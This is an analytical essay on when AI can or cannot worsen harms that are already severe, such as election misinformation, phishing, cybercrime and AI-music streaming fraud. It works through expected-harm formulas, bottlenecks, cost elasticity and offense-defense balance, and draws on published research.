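# When is it true that AI cannot make an already bad problem worse?

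## What does the claim say, and who makes it?

The saturation argument is the claim that a problem is already so bad, or the means of causing it so plentiful, that artificial intelligence (AI) cannot make it noticeably worse. People usually make it in reply to a warning. For example, when someone warns that AI will fill the internet with false news, they reply that the internet is already full of it. When someone worries that a chatbot will explain how to make a poison, they reply that the same information is in any library. Researchers have made the argument in print, the head of at least one large AI company has used a form of it, and it may well be correct in some cases.

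The claim's best-known academic statements concern political misinformation. In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Simon, Altay and Mercier wrote that generative AI (software that produces text, images, sound or video on request) "has very little room to operate", because false stories already cost little to make and many go unnoticed. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), written for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed 78 uses of AI in that year's elections. They suggested that voters' demand for information and misinformation may be "already saturated" in close, polarized races where the leading parties are about equally good at reaching voters. After the 2024 elections, Simon and Altay repeated the "room to operate" phrase in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025) and called any additional campaign content, from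 AI or not, "another drop in the ocean".

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, made a different form of the argument in 2024 while defending the release of AI models that anyone can download. Platformer's *Meta unleashes its Llama* quotes him as saying that the starting point should be whether a model can do more harm than information people can quickly find through Google.

The researchers make this claim only about misinformation. Kapoor and Narayanan set aside the four financial scams in their data because a more convincing video might well matter to a scammer. Simon and colleagues go further and warn that alarm over misinformation risks overshadowing other AI problems, naming scams, identity theft and nonconsensual pornography. So neither work supports the general claim that AI cannot make an already bad problem worse.

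### Three different claims

People who make the argument often run together three claims that need different evidence.

One version of the claim is that the harm is already as large as it can get. If voters already take in all the false content they want, more of it changes nothing, no matter who makes it or how well. This is the strongest of the three versions because it rules out growth from any cause.

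Another argument is that AI makes it easier to produce something that was never scarce. Kapoor and Narayanan had made this case in an earlier post, *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?*, where they wrote that AI gives bad actors "a cost reduction, not new capabilities". They argue that the hard part of spreading disinformation has always been distributing it. Distribution would then be the limiting factor, meaning the scarce input or step that holds a harm at its present level. A harm of this kind may be nowhere near its ceiling. Easier writing does not increase the harm, but easier distribution could make it much larger.

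The remaining claim, which includes Zuckerberg's comparison with Google, is that the same capability is already available elsewhere, from a search engine, a photo editor or another AI system. This claim implies nothing about ceilings, and it can be true of one model and false of the next. Platformer wrote at the time that the comparison seemed sound enough for models that did little more than repeat their training data, but less so for later ones that could reason and carry out complex plans. By July 2025 Zuckerberg was writing that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that Meta will resume releasing some open models. Each of them will need a new comparison with what is already available.

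Suppose a shop selling very cheap crowbars opens in a town with a lot of burglary, and the owner tells worried neighbours that it will make no difference. The owner might mean that burglars already steal everything worth stealing, that they never lacked crowbars and are held back by a shortage of people willing to buy stolen goods, or that the shop next door sells the same crowbar at the same price. Any of these would excuse the shop, but only the first, the ceiling claim, would also let the town ignore a new and eager buyer of stolen goods. The third excuse fails if the shop next door closes.

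Simon and colleagues draw on all three, saying that misinformation was cheap to produce before AI, that Photoshop has long allowed people to make a fake image look real, and that human attention is finite. These points can support one another, but evidence for one is not evidence for the others. For instance, proving that fakes were always cheap would not show that people want no more of them.

### Cannot, has not, and not by much

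The conclusion can also be stronger or weaker. "AI cannot make this worse" is a claim about every future system and every way of using it. "AI has not made this worse so far" is an observation. "AI will not make this worse by much" is a forecast about the size of the effect, with "much" left undefined.

Most of the published work makes a weaker claim than "cannot". Simon and colleagues conclude that existing research suggests "at best modest effects", but note that their evidence comes mostly from wealthy democracies and that they cannot rule out a larger effect elsewhere. Kapoor and Narayanan report that AI misinformation had much less impact than people had feared in the countries that had voted in 2024 by the time they wrote. They also say they don't think more effective AI disinformation is only a matter of time. That prediction rests on their view of why people seek out misinformation,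 and their count of 78 cases could not establish it alone.

The argument most often goes wrong when it moves from "has not" to "cannot". Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, agree that generative AI did not cause the catastrophe that some had feared in 2024, but warn that this "should not be mistaken for stability". Whether observers find an effect also depends on what they look for. According to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic*, the Alan Turing Institute found no significant evidence that AI had altered results. That test would miss an effect if AI shifted thousands of votes in a race that a candidate won by a million.

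### Why "very bad" does not mean "at its maximum"

A severe problem can still get worse, because severity describes how large a harm is now, not how large it can become. Yet much of the argument's everyday appeal comes from the problem's severity. To show that a harm has reached its ceiling, one needs a reason it cannot grow, such as a fixed number of victims or a fixed amount of attention.

The severity of a problem can even count against the argument, because a given percentage increase does more damage when the problem is already worse. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, cite an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. If AI raised that figure by 2%, a number chosen only for illustration, the increase would be $10 billion a year. That is about 60% of the $16.6 billion in losses that victims reported to the FBI's internet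 crime centre in 2024. The same 2% increase in a $5 billion problem would be $100 million.

An extra $10 billion would probably go unnoticed, because the 90% confidence interval around the $500 billion estimate runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. When someone says that AI has made no visible difference to a very large harm, it helps to ask how big a difference would have been visible.

### Attempts, success and damage

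To say more exactly when the argument holds, it helps to break harm into parts. Anterola and colleagues do this for the misuse of AI with a formula that risk analysts use in many fields:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

Harm here is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that each succeeds and the damage each success does. The harm AI adds is this product with AI minus the same product without it, so AI can make things worse by raising any of the three terms. The paper's own calculations for cyberattacks use inputs that it describes as illustrative assumptions. In these calculations, AI raises the number of attacks and, for the three least capable of five classes of attacker, the success rate. Damage per successful attack stays fixed.

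Suppose criminals make a million attempts a year, one in a thousand succeeds, and each success costs the victim $5,000. The expected harm is then $5 million, from 1,000 successes. If AI doubles the number of attempts and changes nothing else, the harm doubles to $10 million. If people also become warier as attempts increase, and the success rate halves, the harm stays at $5 million. If the success rate falls by only a quarter, there are 1,500 successes and the harm is $7.5 million. Small increases also compound, so if the number of attempts, the success rate and the loss per success each rise by 10%, the harm rises by about 33%.

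AI therefore only avoids adding to expected harm if it raises none of the three terms, or if a fall in one fully offsets a rise in another.

The case about misinformation relies mainly on an offset. Simon and colleagues accept that AI may increase the supply of false content, but argue that people can only look at so much. In the terms of the formula, if twice as many false posts compete for the same amount of attention, each post has about half the chance of being seen, and the total stays the same. This is a reasonable argument, but it works only if the lower chance of each post being seen comes close to cancelling out the increase in posts.

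The claim that a capability is available elsewhere mostly concerns an attacker's chance of success. Uplift is the improvement in that chance from using AI, and there is none if a search engine would have served the attacker equally well. But a tool no better than a search engine could still increase the number of attempts, and it can add harm if it draws in people who would never have bothered to search. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) counts attackers separately from attempts per attacker, because AI may tempt new people to attack as well as speed up those who already do.

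### Compared with what?

Every version of the argument compares a world containing the AI system with another situation, called the baseline. Marginal risk is the risk that the system adds above that baseline. Murray and colleagues first estimate each part of a scenario with little or no use of AI, relying on historical rates and past incidents, and then estimate the same parts with AI. The marginal risk is the difference between the totals. The saturation argument is that the baseline is high and the marginal risk is close to zero. These two claims are independent, so evidence for a high baseline does not establish the disputed claim that the marginal risk is close to zero.

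The choice of baseline can determine the answer in advance. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that developers differ in whether they compare against human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous models or their competitors' models.

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) define the marginal risk of models that anyone can download as how much they increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. They surveyed seven kinds of misuse, including disinformation, scams and biological weapons, and found that in most cases past studies had not clearly assessed marginal risk. Many warnings had described something dangerous that a model could do without checking whether people could already do it. But the lack of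 good evidence for added risk does not show that the added risk is small or absent.

### An old kind of argument, and a useful one

The economist Albert Hirschman described an argument similar to the saturation argument in *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), a study of how conservatives had opposed reform since the French Revolution. He called it the futility thesis, which holds that attempts to change society will "simply fail to 'make a dent'" (quoted in *Reactionary rhetoric*). The saturation argument holds that a technology cannot make a situation worse, and in practice it often leads to the futility thesis. If AI adds nothing to a harm, restricting AI will not reduce that harm, so the proposed rule is pointless.

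The resemblance is a reason to examine the argument more closely, but it does not refute it, because some reforms are futile. A review essay in The New York Review of Books says Hirschman showed that the standard objections to reform are "often wrong", which leaves room for them to be right sometimes. Writing later in The American Prospect, Hirschman told reformers to know these objections and take them seriously, since opponents are good at spotting the real dangers in a proposal. In the same article, he criticizes reformers for their habit of claiming that disaster will follow unless everyone adopts their plan at once.

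The warnings about AI and the 2024 elections partly followed this pattern. A vice-president of the European Commission, quoted by Tech Policy Press, compared deepfakes of politicians to "an atomic bomb". Six weeks before the US vote, more than half of Americans were extremely or very concerned that AI would spread misleading information. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* judges that the "sky is falling" story rested on very little evidence. The saturation argument is useful against warnings like these because anyone who answers it has to explain what was limiting the harm before and how AI changes that.

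False alarms also do harm. Simon and colleagues point out that excessive warnings can reduce people's trust in accurate news, which is part of what the warnings were meant to protect. False alarms can also misdirect effort. If distribution is what limits disinformation, watermarks and detectors for AI-generated content "solve a non-problem", as Kapoor and Narayanan put it. They would rather strengthen fact-checking. Simon and Altay worry that the focus on AI draws attention away from older threats to elections, such as rules that keep eligible people from voting and the intimidation of election officials.

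## What has to be true for a harm to have reached its limit?

Six conditions could keep AI from adding to a harm: what AI makes easier to get was never scarce; no more victims or attention are available; everyone willing to attack already can; defences grow as fast as attacks; the damage from each event is capped; and the damage does not cause further damage. Most of these limit only one term of the expected-harm formula, so the argument that AI cannot make a problem worse usually needs several of them at once. For example, even if no theft can exceed $500, total losses can double if the number of thefts doubles.

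### AI cheapens something that was not the limiting factor

Florêncio and Herley (2011) argued in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* that online thieves targeting American bank accounts around 2010 had far more stolen passwords than they could use. Banks can reverse a transfer that needs only a password, so a thief needs a "money mule", someone who receives the stolen money in their own account and forwards it by an irreversible route such as Western Union. Mules were hard to find, and the paper cites a Cisco estimate that there could be as many as 10,000 stolen logins for every available mule. One network of infected computers collected 8,310 banking passwords in ten days, a rate of about 303,000 a year. Most mules handled a single transfer, so using all those passwords would have taken roughly as many mules.

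A tool that stole passwords twice as fast would have changed very little. In the formula, the number of attempts thieves can complete stays the same, because each one needs a mule.

A large unused stock of whatever AI makes cheaper, offered at a very low price, suggests that a harm has reached its limit. Sellers on criminal forums offered access to accounts for 5% or less of the money in them, which makes sense if emptying the account is the hard part. These were asking prices, though, and Florêncio and Herley knew of no published report of anyone observing a completed sale.

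The condition fails if AI also helps with the scarce step. Thieves recruited mules with half-plausible stories about working from home, and a system that writes convincing job offers might ease the shortage of mules. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, give a similar example from social media, where AI-written propaganda is little use without accounts that look authentic. They suggest that platforms could make such accounts harder to get by checking identity documents or charging a small fee.

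### How much does free writing buy?

Often no single input is scarce, and an attacker can buy more of everything at the going price. The possible gain then depends on how much of the total cost AI removes. If AI makes writing free and the budget stays fixed:

largest possible campaign, compared with before = 1 ÷ (1 − writing's share of the cost)

Suppose an AI system makes writing free for a propaganda campaign with a fixed budget. If writing was 10% of the campaign's cost (the percentages here are illustrative), the same budget now buys at most 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.11, times as much propaganda. If writing was 80% of the cost, the same AI system lets the budget buy up to five times as much.

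Computer scientists call this rule Amdahl's law. The part of a job that a tool cannot speed up limits how much the tool can speed up the whole job. *The Novelty Bottleneck*, a 2026 paper on AI-assisted work, builds on this law. If AI only halves the cost of writing, the campaign where writing is 80% of the cost grows by about two thirds, much less than if writing were free.

The calculation assumes that other prices stay the same and that attackers don't increase their budgets. An attacker who gets more for each dollar may spend more, depending on the elasticity of attacks (how strongly the number of attacks responds to their price).

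### The victims or the attention have run out

In *A Profitless Endeavor* (2008), Herley and Florêncio compared phishing, which tricks people into typing their passwords into a fake website, with fishing in open waters. The money within phishers' reach is limited and replenished slowly. Each theft reduces it, possibly by more than the amount stolen, because victims become careful with whatever they have left. When there is little phishing, more effort brings in more money. Past a certain point, phishers deplete the money faster than it is replenished, and their yearly take falls.

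In a simple curve of this kind, the take is proportional to e × (1 − e), where e is the phishers' total effort as a share of the effort that would empty the pool. For example, raising e from 10% to 20% increases the take by 78%. Raising it from 60% to 80% reduces the take by a third, even though there is more phishing.

Herley and Florêncio believed that phishing had already passed the point where more effort increases the total stolen. It was easy to start, so newcomers would keep arriving until it paid no better than other work open to them. If so, making phishing easier would reduce the total stolen. But this conclusion depends on phishing being easy to start. When an attack takes weeks of skilled labour, few people will find it worthwhile, and their combined effort may stop well short of that point. Making the attack easier would then increase the harm.

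When a pool is exhausted, the number of successes, which is the first two terms of the formula taken together, is fixed. Showing that this has happened requires evidence that the return per attempt falls at least as fast as attempts rise. Herley and Florêncio had good evidence that phishing activity was growing, but no reliable series of losses over time. They estimated annual US losses at about $61 million and warned that this could easily be off by a factor of two or more. Their model predicted the falling total, but they had not measured it.

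### Everyone willing to attack already can

If a lack of skill or money stops nobody from attacking, AI cannot add attackers by lowering those barriers. But each attacker could still make more attempts.

Phishing in 2008 was fairly close to its limit. Herley and Florêncio mention a phisher who had bought the necessary software for $60. Complex attacks are further from theirs. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) note that finding a software flaw unknown to the program's maker can take months of expert research. Requirements like this have kept complex attacks mostly in the hands of well-resourced groups.

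If a capable, cheap tool appeared and no new kind of attacker followed, that would be evidence for the condition. Records of AI misuse do not always show whether this has happened. Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind drew on more than 12,000 cases of people trying to use AI in cyberattacks, but one of their main sources covers hacking groups that Google already knew about. Those groups could attack before they had AI, so their behaviour reveals little about people who could not.

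### Defences grow as fast as attacks

Florêncio and Herley observe that when password theft becomes common, browsers add warnings, hosting companies remove fake sites faster and banks work harder to detect fraud. These responses lower the chance that an attempt succeeds.

Other defences act on the rest of the formula. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between avoiding a harmful use of AI, defending against it and remedying the damage. A company worried about targeted phishing could reduce the number of attempts by making its staff's contact details harder to find. Training staff to recognize the messages would lower the success rate. Planting false documents on its servers would make a successful theft less damaging.

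The condition holds only if these responses fully offset the rise in attempts. One would want to see this happen repeatedly and quickly, because losses pile up while defenders catch up. Bernardi and colleagues also point out that adaptation usually takes deliberate effort. Pedestrian deaths in the United Kingdom, for example, fell partly because of speed limits and road safety campaigns, and partly because people took more care.

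Defence also costs money. Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, a figure that includes spending on security. By that measure, the harm has grown if thefts stay level only because banks spend twice as much on preventing them.

### Each event can only do so much damage

Thieves who used money mules favoured transfers of just under $10,000 because American banks have to report larger ones. When losses cluster below a threshold like this, and stay there as attackers become more skilled, the harm from each successful attack probably has a cap.

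A cap can limit one party's loss while leaving someone else to bear the rest. US rules hold consumers liable for no more than $50 when someone steals from their account electronically, and most banks refund everything. In Florêncio and Herley's example, a thief moves $9,000 from a victim's account to a money mule, who keeps $900 and forwards $8,100. When the bank reverses the transfer, the victim gets the $9,000 back and the mule loses $8,100. If the mule cannot pay, the bank may have to bear the loss.

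A cap on the harm from each event limits the total only if the number of events is also limited. If there were only 1,000 money mules a year, to use an invented number, and each handled one transfer of less than $10,000, thieves could not take more than $10 million this way, no matter how many passwords they stole.

### The damage does not compound

The formula describes a single period, such as a year. Harm compounds when this year's damage raises next year's attempts, success rate or losses, perhaps because stolen money pays for better attacks. Even a weak effect adds up. For example, if each year's harm made the next year's 5% larger, the yearly harm would be 63% larger after ten years.

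Where harm does not compound, all three terms should return to their earlier levels after a burst of attacks. Herley and Florêncio's fishing model has the opposite of compounding, since money that one phisher steals is no longer there for the next. But they also say that the erosion of trust in email and online shopping matters more than the stolen money. They note that if stolen money were the only problem, one could solve it by encouraging as many people as possible to take up phishing. Trust could keep eroding while the amount stolen fell.

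### A flood of songs

On the French music streaming service Deezer, the supply of songs has grown very quickly while people's listening time has not. AI-generated songs made up roughly 10% of daily uploads when Deezer began counting them in January 2025 (The Next Web, 2026). *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), a Deezer press release from October, reports nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. But these tracks make up only 1–3% of streams. Listening time seems to be the limiting factor, and most of the extra songs get few plays.

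However, AI tracks' share of streams has grown. In June 2025, Deezer was receiving a little over 20,000 AI tracks a day, and they drew about 0.5% of streams (Deezer, 2025). Daily AI uploads have since grown by a factor of about four and a half, and the share of streams has grown by a factor of between two and six.

Much of that increase came from machines. Deezer classed up to 70% of the streams of AI tracks as fraudulent in its June 2025 announcement, and up to 85% for 2025 as a whole. Taking those figures at face value, real listeners' plays of AI songs made up about 0.15% of all streams in mid-2025. If the 85% still applies, they now make up between 0.15% and 0.45%, so their share may have stayed level or as much as tripled.

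It is also unclear whether low demand keeps the figure low. In *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026), Deezer attributes the small share to its own policy of keeping AI tracks out of recommendations and editorial playlists. If so, Deezer is at least partly an example of defences growing with supply. In a blind test Deezer commissioned, 97% of people could not tell AI songs from a human one, so listeners could not easily have avoided AI songs by ear. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, adds that nearly 57% of the people who joined from other services in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their library. One track is not much, but it means that AI songs reach ordinary listeners on other services.

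Someone can commit streaming fraud without any human listeners by generating thousands of songs, uploading them in bulk and paying for bots to play them. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) explains that musicians worry about this because Spotify, Apple Music and several other services divide royalties according to each artist's share of total streams. If undetected bots accounted for 2% of streams on a service that pays out $100 million, the fraudsters would take $2 million from everyone else (these numbers are also invented). Deezer removes the fraudulent streams it detects from the royalty pool and says that the effect on its musicians is minimal. Someone who measured only what people listen to would find a harm close to its limit and miss the fraud.

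### Adding supply and taking it away

The simplest test for a limit is whether harm rises with supply. If stolen passwords or false stories become much more plentiful and the harm stays level, something else is probably limiting it. The test has to measure harm, but much of the available data measures activity. Herley and Florêncio complain that most figures on phishing counted emails and fake sites, which could increase while the amount stolen fell. The test also has to cover every place the harm might show up. If applications double at an office already at full capacity, it will process the same number of cases, but its backlog will grow.

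We can't tell from a flat response alone which condition caused it. Exhausted demand and a good filter produce the same result until someone turns the filter off. Comparing Deezer with a similar service that recommends AI songs as freely as any others could show which one applies in its case.

The other test is to take supply away. If supply was not the limit, removing some of it should not reduce the harm. Suppose there really were 10,000 stolen passwords for every mule. If police destroyed 90% of the passwords, there would still be 1,000 per mule, and the thefts would continue as before. But arresting half the mules should cut the thefts by about half, at least until the thieves recruited more.

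Sudden removals are rare, although the 2008 shutdown of a company that hosted spammers was one. Deezer may provide another. In July 2026 it announced that it would take down AI tracks used for streaming fraud, along with any that nobody had played for six months. Only removing the fraudsters' tracks is a useful test, because deleting unplayed songs cannot change what people hear. Fraud made up 8% of all streams on Deezer in 2025. If it stays near 8% after the removals, fraudsters can probably manage with other songs, but if it drops and stays down, the AI tracks were adding to the fraud. Someone would need to check that the number of AI tracks available to fraudsters fell, because they can quickly upload thousands of replacements.

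Neither test shows what happens outside the range it covers. If doubling a supply has no effect, increasing it a hundredfold still might.

### When a study finds nothing

Many studies are too small to detect the change in dispute. Herley and Florêncio reviewed the surveys behind the best-known estimates of phishing and found that, in all but one, the margin of error was larger than the share of people who said they had been victims. One estimate of national losses came from about three victims in a survey of 4,000 people. Two surveys for the same period gave rates of 0.07% and 0.5%, a difference that was still within the margin of error.

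The research firm Gartner has been criticized for announcing that phishing had "soared" in 2007 when the increase it measured was smaller than its surveys' margin of error. The same surveys could not have shown that phishing had stayed level either.

Herley and Florêncio estimated that about 0.37% of internet users gave their password to a phishing site each year. At that rate, a random survey of 4,000 users would find around 15 victims, though chance alone could put the number anywhere from about 8 to 23. If AI raised the true rate by a quarter, the expected number would rise to between 18 and 19, and the survey couldn't distinguish that increase from chance. An 80% chance of detecting it would require two surveys, one before and one after, of about 76,000 people each.

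Losses in dollars are harder still, because a few large ones can dominate the total. In a survey for the US Federal Trade Commission, one respondent claimed to have lost $485,000 to identity theft. The researchers left the claim out because it seemed inconsistent with the record. Including it would have raised the national estimate from $15.6 billion to $27.9 billion.

Larger studies help less than one might expect. Florêncio and Herley had also measured phishing directly, through a browser toolbar with 436,000 users. Over three weeks they counted 101 people who typed a password they had used before into a known phishing site. Two measurements of that size, a year apart, could not reliably distinguish a 20% increase from chance.

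A finding of no effect is useful when the researchers also report how large an effect they could have missed. A study showing that losses rose by no more than 3% supports the argument that the harm has reached its limit. Without that upper bound, the true increase might be 3% or 30% even though the study found no significant increase.

### Why a limit can lapse

Even a well-measured limit applies only to the tools that existed when it was measured. Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 hacking challenges. It solved 11, including one of the 12 hard ones. They concluded that AI mainly helped attackers work faster and at a larger scale, without giving them breakthrough abilities. That conclusion was reasonable for the model they tested, but the model is now several generations old, so the result should not settle what current models add.

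When an attack needs several steps, AI progress can look unimportant for years and then matter a great deal. Anterola and colleagues calculate the chance that such an attack succeeds by multiplying the chances for each step, given that the earlier ones have worked. Suppose, for illustration, that the chances for three steps are 90%, 80% and 5%, so 3.6% of attempts succeed. An AI system that makes the first step certain raises this only to 4%. If a later system also raises the chance for the last step from 5% to 50%, 40% of attempts succeed.

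The cost calculation changes in the same way. In the propaganda campaign where writing was 10% of the cost, if a second system halved all the remaining costs, the original budget would buy 2.2 times as much as it did before AI.

Some limits should last longer than others. People will not have more hours in the day to listen to music, however capable AI becomes. A limit that comes from a shortage of expertise is much less likely to last, because AI developers are trying to supply that expertise.

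When a limit on a harm stops holding, statistics on that harm are likely to show it late. Goldstein and Sastry's framework for assessing misuse, as summarized by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, separates whether a system can do something harmful, how well it does it and whether anyone uses it that way. A system can become good at a task before anyone uses it to cause harm, so testing AI systems on the scarce step, the one that has limited the harm, can give earlier warning than crime figures. Rodriguez and colleagues propose tracking a "basket" of typical cyberattacks, much as statisticians track a basket of goods to measure inflation, and checking how far each new AI system lowers the cost of the stages that have held attackers back.

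## How much harm follows when attacks become cheaper?

Cheaper attacks can increase the number of attacks in three ways, all of which *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) described more than four years before ChatGPT appeared. First, people who already attack can do so at a much higher rate if an AI system is "scalable", meaning that more computing power or more copies let it do the task many more times. Second, people who lacked the money or skill to attack can start if a system is "efficient", meaning that it does a task faster or more cheaply than a person. Third, people who have little to steal become worth attacking once each attempt costs little.

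Brundage and colleagues' main example is spear phishing, in which the attacker writes to a particular person while posing as a friend or colleague. The attacker has to choose a victim, find out whom they know and write something believable. Ordinary phishing skips this research and makes up for a very low success rate by sending huge numbers of messages. They expected AI to weaken this trade-off between scale and effectiveness. Attackers might send personalized messages in bulk, perhaps in languages they don't speak, which would raise both the number of attempts and the chance of success.

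They also give a non-financial reason, which is that people may be more willing to attack if they expect that nobody will trace the attack to them and that they will never have to face the victim.

Harm may not rise in proportion to the number of attacks. New attackers may be less skilled than existing ones, and the new victims may have less to lose. If the number of attacks doubles but the additional ones do half as much damage on average, harm rises by 50%.

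### How strongly do attacks respond to cost?

If elasticity (how strongly attacks respond to their cost) stays the same as the cost falls, then:

number of attacks, compared with before = (old cost ÷ new cost)^elasticity

Suppose the cost of an attack falls to a tenth of what it was. With an elasticity of 0, the number of attacks stays the same. With an elasticity of 0.3 it doubles, and with an elasticity of 1 it rises tenfold. Anyone who says cheaper attacks will change nothing is assuming that the elasticity is close to zero or that something else will cancel out the extra attacks.

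At an elasticity of 1, attackers spend the same total as before, like the propaganda campaign with a fixed budget. At 0.3 they make twice as many attacks but spend 80% less in total, and at 0 they keep all the savings.

Cost here means the cost of the whole attack, including the risk of prison and the trouble of moving stolen money. If writing makes up 20% of that cost and AI makes writing free, the attack becomes only 20% cheaper. Attacks then rise by 25% if their elasticity with respect to cost is 1, and by about 7% if it is 0.3.

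Elasticity can also change as the technology changes. A criminal who has to supervise every attack only has time for so many, however cheap the tools are. Anterola and colleagues point out that if AI systems carry out whole attacks by themselves, the number of attacks may come to depend on the AI's capabilities rather than the number of attackers.

### Who is close to attacking?

In *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*, Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023) offer a model that helps explain why the response to cost varies. Fine-tuning means training an existing AI model further, usually on a small set of specialized examples. Chan and colleagues worry that as fine-tuning gets cheaper, more people will adapt downloadable models to help with attacks.

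In the model, each potential attacker has a net benefit, which is the gain from attacking minus the cost. A person attacks if their net benefit is above zero. Cheaper fine-tuning lowers the cost without changing anyone's motives, so everyone's net benefit rises, and some people who would not have attacked before now do.

The number of people who cross zero depends on how many started just below it. The table shows this for an invented group of 100,000 people whose net benefits follow a bell curve. In each row, AI raises everyone's net benefit by half a standard deviation (the usual measure of how spread out a group is).

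| Where the average person starts | Attackers before | Attackers after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations below zero | 135 | 621 | 4.6 times as many |
| 1 standard deviation below zero | 15,866 | 30,854 | 1.9 times as many |
| 3 standard deviations above zero | 99,865 | 99,977 | 0.1% more |

The saturation argument holds in the bottom row, where nearly everyone who might attack already does. The problem in the middle row is also severe, with almost 16,000 attackers, but the same fall in cost adds another 15,000. The rarest kind of attack increases by the largest percentage.

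Chan and colleagues consider several reasons why cheaper fine-tuning might not increase harm. One is that governments can use AI to detect and punish attackers, which would make attacking riskier. They doubt that this added risk would offset the attackers' savings. They think the main thing governments lack is sensors in the right places, which AI does not supply. When an attacker is in another country, the obstacle to punishment is usually jurisdiction.

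The main obstacle for some would-be attackers may also be a lack of expertise, suitable training data or unwritten practical know-how, rather than the cost of computing. Cheaper fine-tuning would help them much less. Even if attacks increase, total harm could fall if the same technology improves defences, for example by finding software flaws so that someone can fix them.

Chan and colleagues' reply about governments is more convincing for their own example, chemical attacks by small groups, than for cybercrime. Companies provide much of the defence against cybercrime, and they can repair their software before anyone attacks it, without having to identify or punish anybody. Chan and colleagues also limit their claim to hazard, which they define as how common and severe the sources of harm are, and leave out how exposed or vulnerable people are. Their model gives good reason to expect more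 attackers, but it doesn't establish that total harm will rise.

### When few people want to attack

Although very few people want to commit mass murder, better tools can greatly increase the number of capable attackers if hardly any of those people are currently able to act. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 800 people worldwide want to carry out a certain kind of attack and 0.1% of them are able to. That gives 0.8 capable attackers. If AI raises the share to 5%, there are 40, a fiftyfold increase, even though the number of people who want to attack stays the same.

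If 95% of the 800 willing people were already able to attack, AI could add at most 40 to the existing 760, an increase of about 5%. So the argument that AI adds nothing depends on the share of willing people who are already able, and showing that few people are willing is not enough to support it.

Past experience is a poor guide in such a case. If each of the 800 people who want to carry out an attack has an independent 0.1% chance of being able to, there is a 45% chance that none of them can. A history without attacks could therefore mean that nobody wants to carry one out, or that 800 people want to but cannot.

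People who are able to attack may still fail or get caught, but the police would have to stop 98% of them to bring the number back from 40 to 0.8. Trials with weapon-related tasks can test whether AI raises the share of people who are able to attack by anything like this much.

### When defenders get the same tools

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who also co-wrote the 2018 report, examine how the balance between attackers and defenders changes as both sides invest more, rather than who has the advantage today. Chan and colleagues cite the paper when they note that substantial uncertainty remains about the answer.

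A simple example shows how the advantage can change hands. Imagine a program with 100 flaws. Attackers and defenders search for them separately, and each side has the same chance of finding any given flaw. Defenders fix everything they find before anyone can exploit it, so attackers can use only the flaws that they find and defenders miss:

usable flaws = 100 × chance of finding a flaw × (1 − chance of finding a flaw)

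When the chance is 10%, attackers have 9 usable flaws. If better AI raises it to 50% for both sides, attackers have 25. At 90%, attackers are back to 9 because defenders have fixed nearly all the flaws. Equal progress on both sides therefore helps attackers at first and defenders later, so an early rise in harm doesn't show that harm will keep growing.

Defenders gain much less if owners don't install the fixes. If each flaw has a 90% chance of being found and owners install only 60% of the fixes, attackers still have about 41 usable flaws.

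Defenders have begun to find more flaws. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), as saying that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month. But NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* warns that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers. In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) likewise expect AI to favour attackers in the short term, though they think a coordinated effort could eventually give defenders the advantage.

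In an illustrative calculation, Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026, would add about $68 billion a year to the harm from cyberattacks if defenders did not use AI. About $50 billion of this would come from common attacks such as phishing and ordinary malware, where the researchers believe defensive AI is most mature. If defenders used AI to offset half of that $50 billion, the total increase would fall to about $43 billion. If they offset all of it, about $18 billion would remain. The dollar figures depend on the assumptions behind them, but the calculation shows that defenders could offset much of the added harm and still leave an increase.

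### What experts expected from AI in cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimated how AI affects nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. It compared the AI of late 2025 with a baseline of little or no AI. Expected harm rose in seven of the nine, with the largest increase in amateur phishing.

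No single term of the expected-harm formula explained the increases. The number of attempts per attacker was never the main cause, partly because the estimators thought that more attempts would raise the risk of arrest and require more infrastructure. If they are right, most of the increase comes from something other than the same criminals sending more of the same attacks.

The evidence on new targets was mixed. Murray and colleagues modelled ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock or steal data and demand payment, on small and large companies. In the model, AI increased the number of attackers targeting small companies but hardly increased the number targeting large ones. For attacks on infrastructure such as power or water, AI increased the number of attackers targeting large facilities more than the number targeting small ones, but successful attacks on large facilities rose by less.

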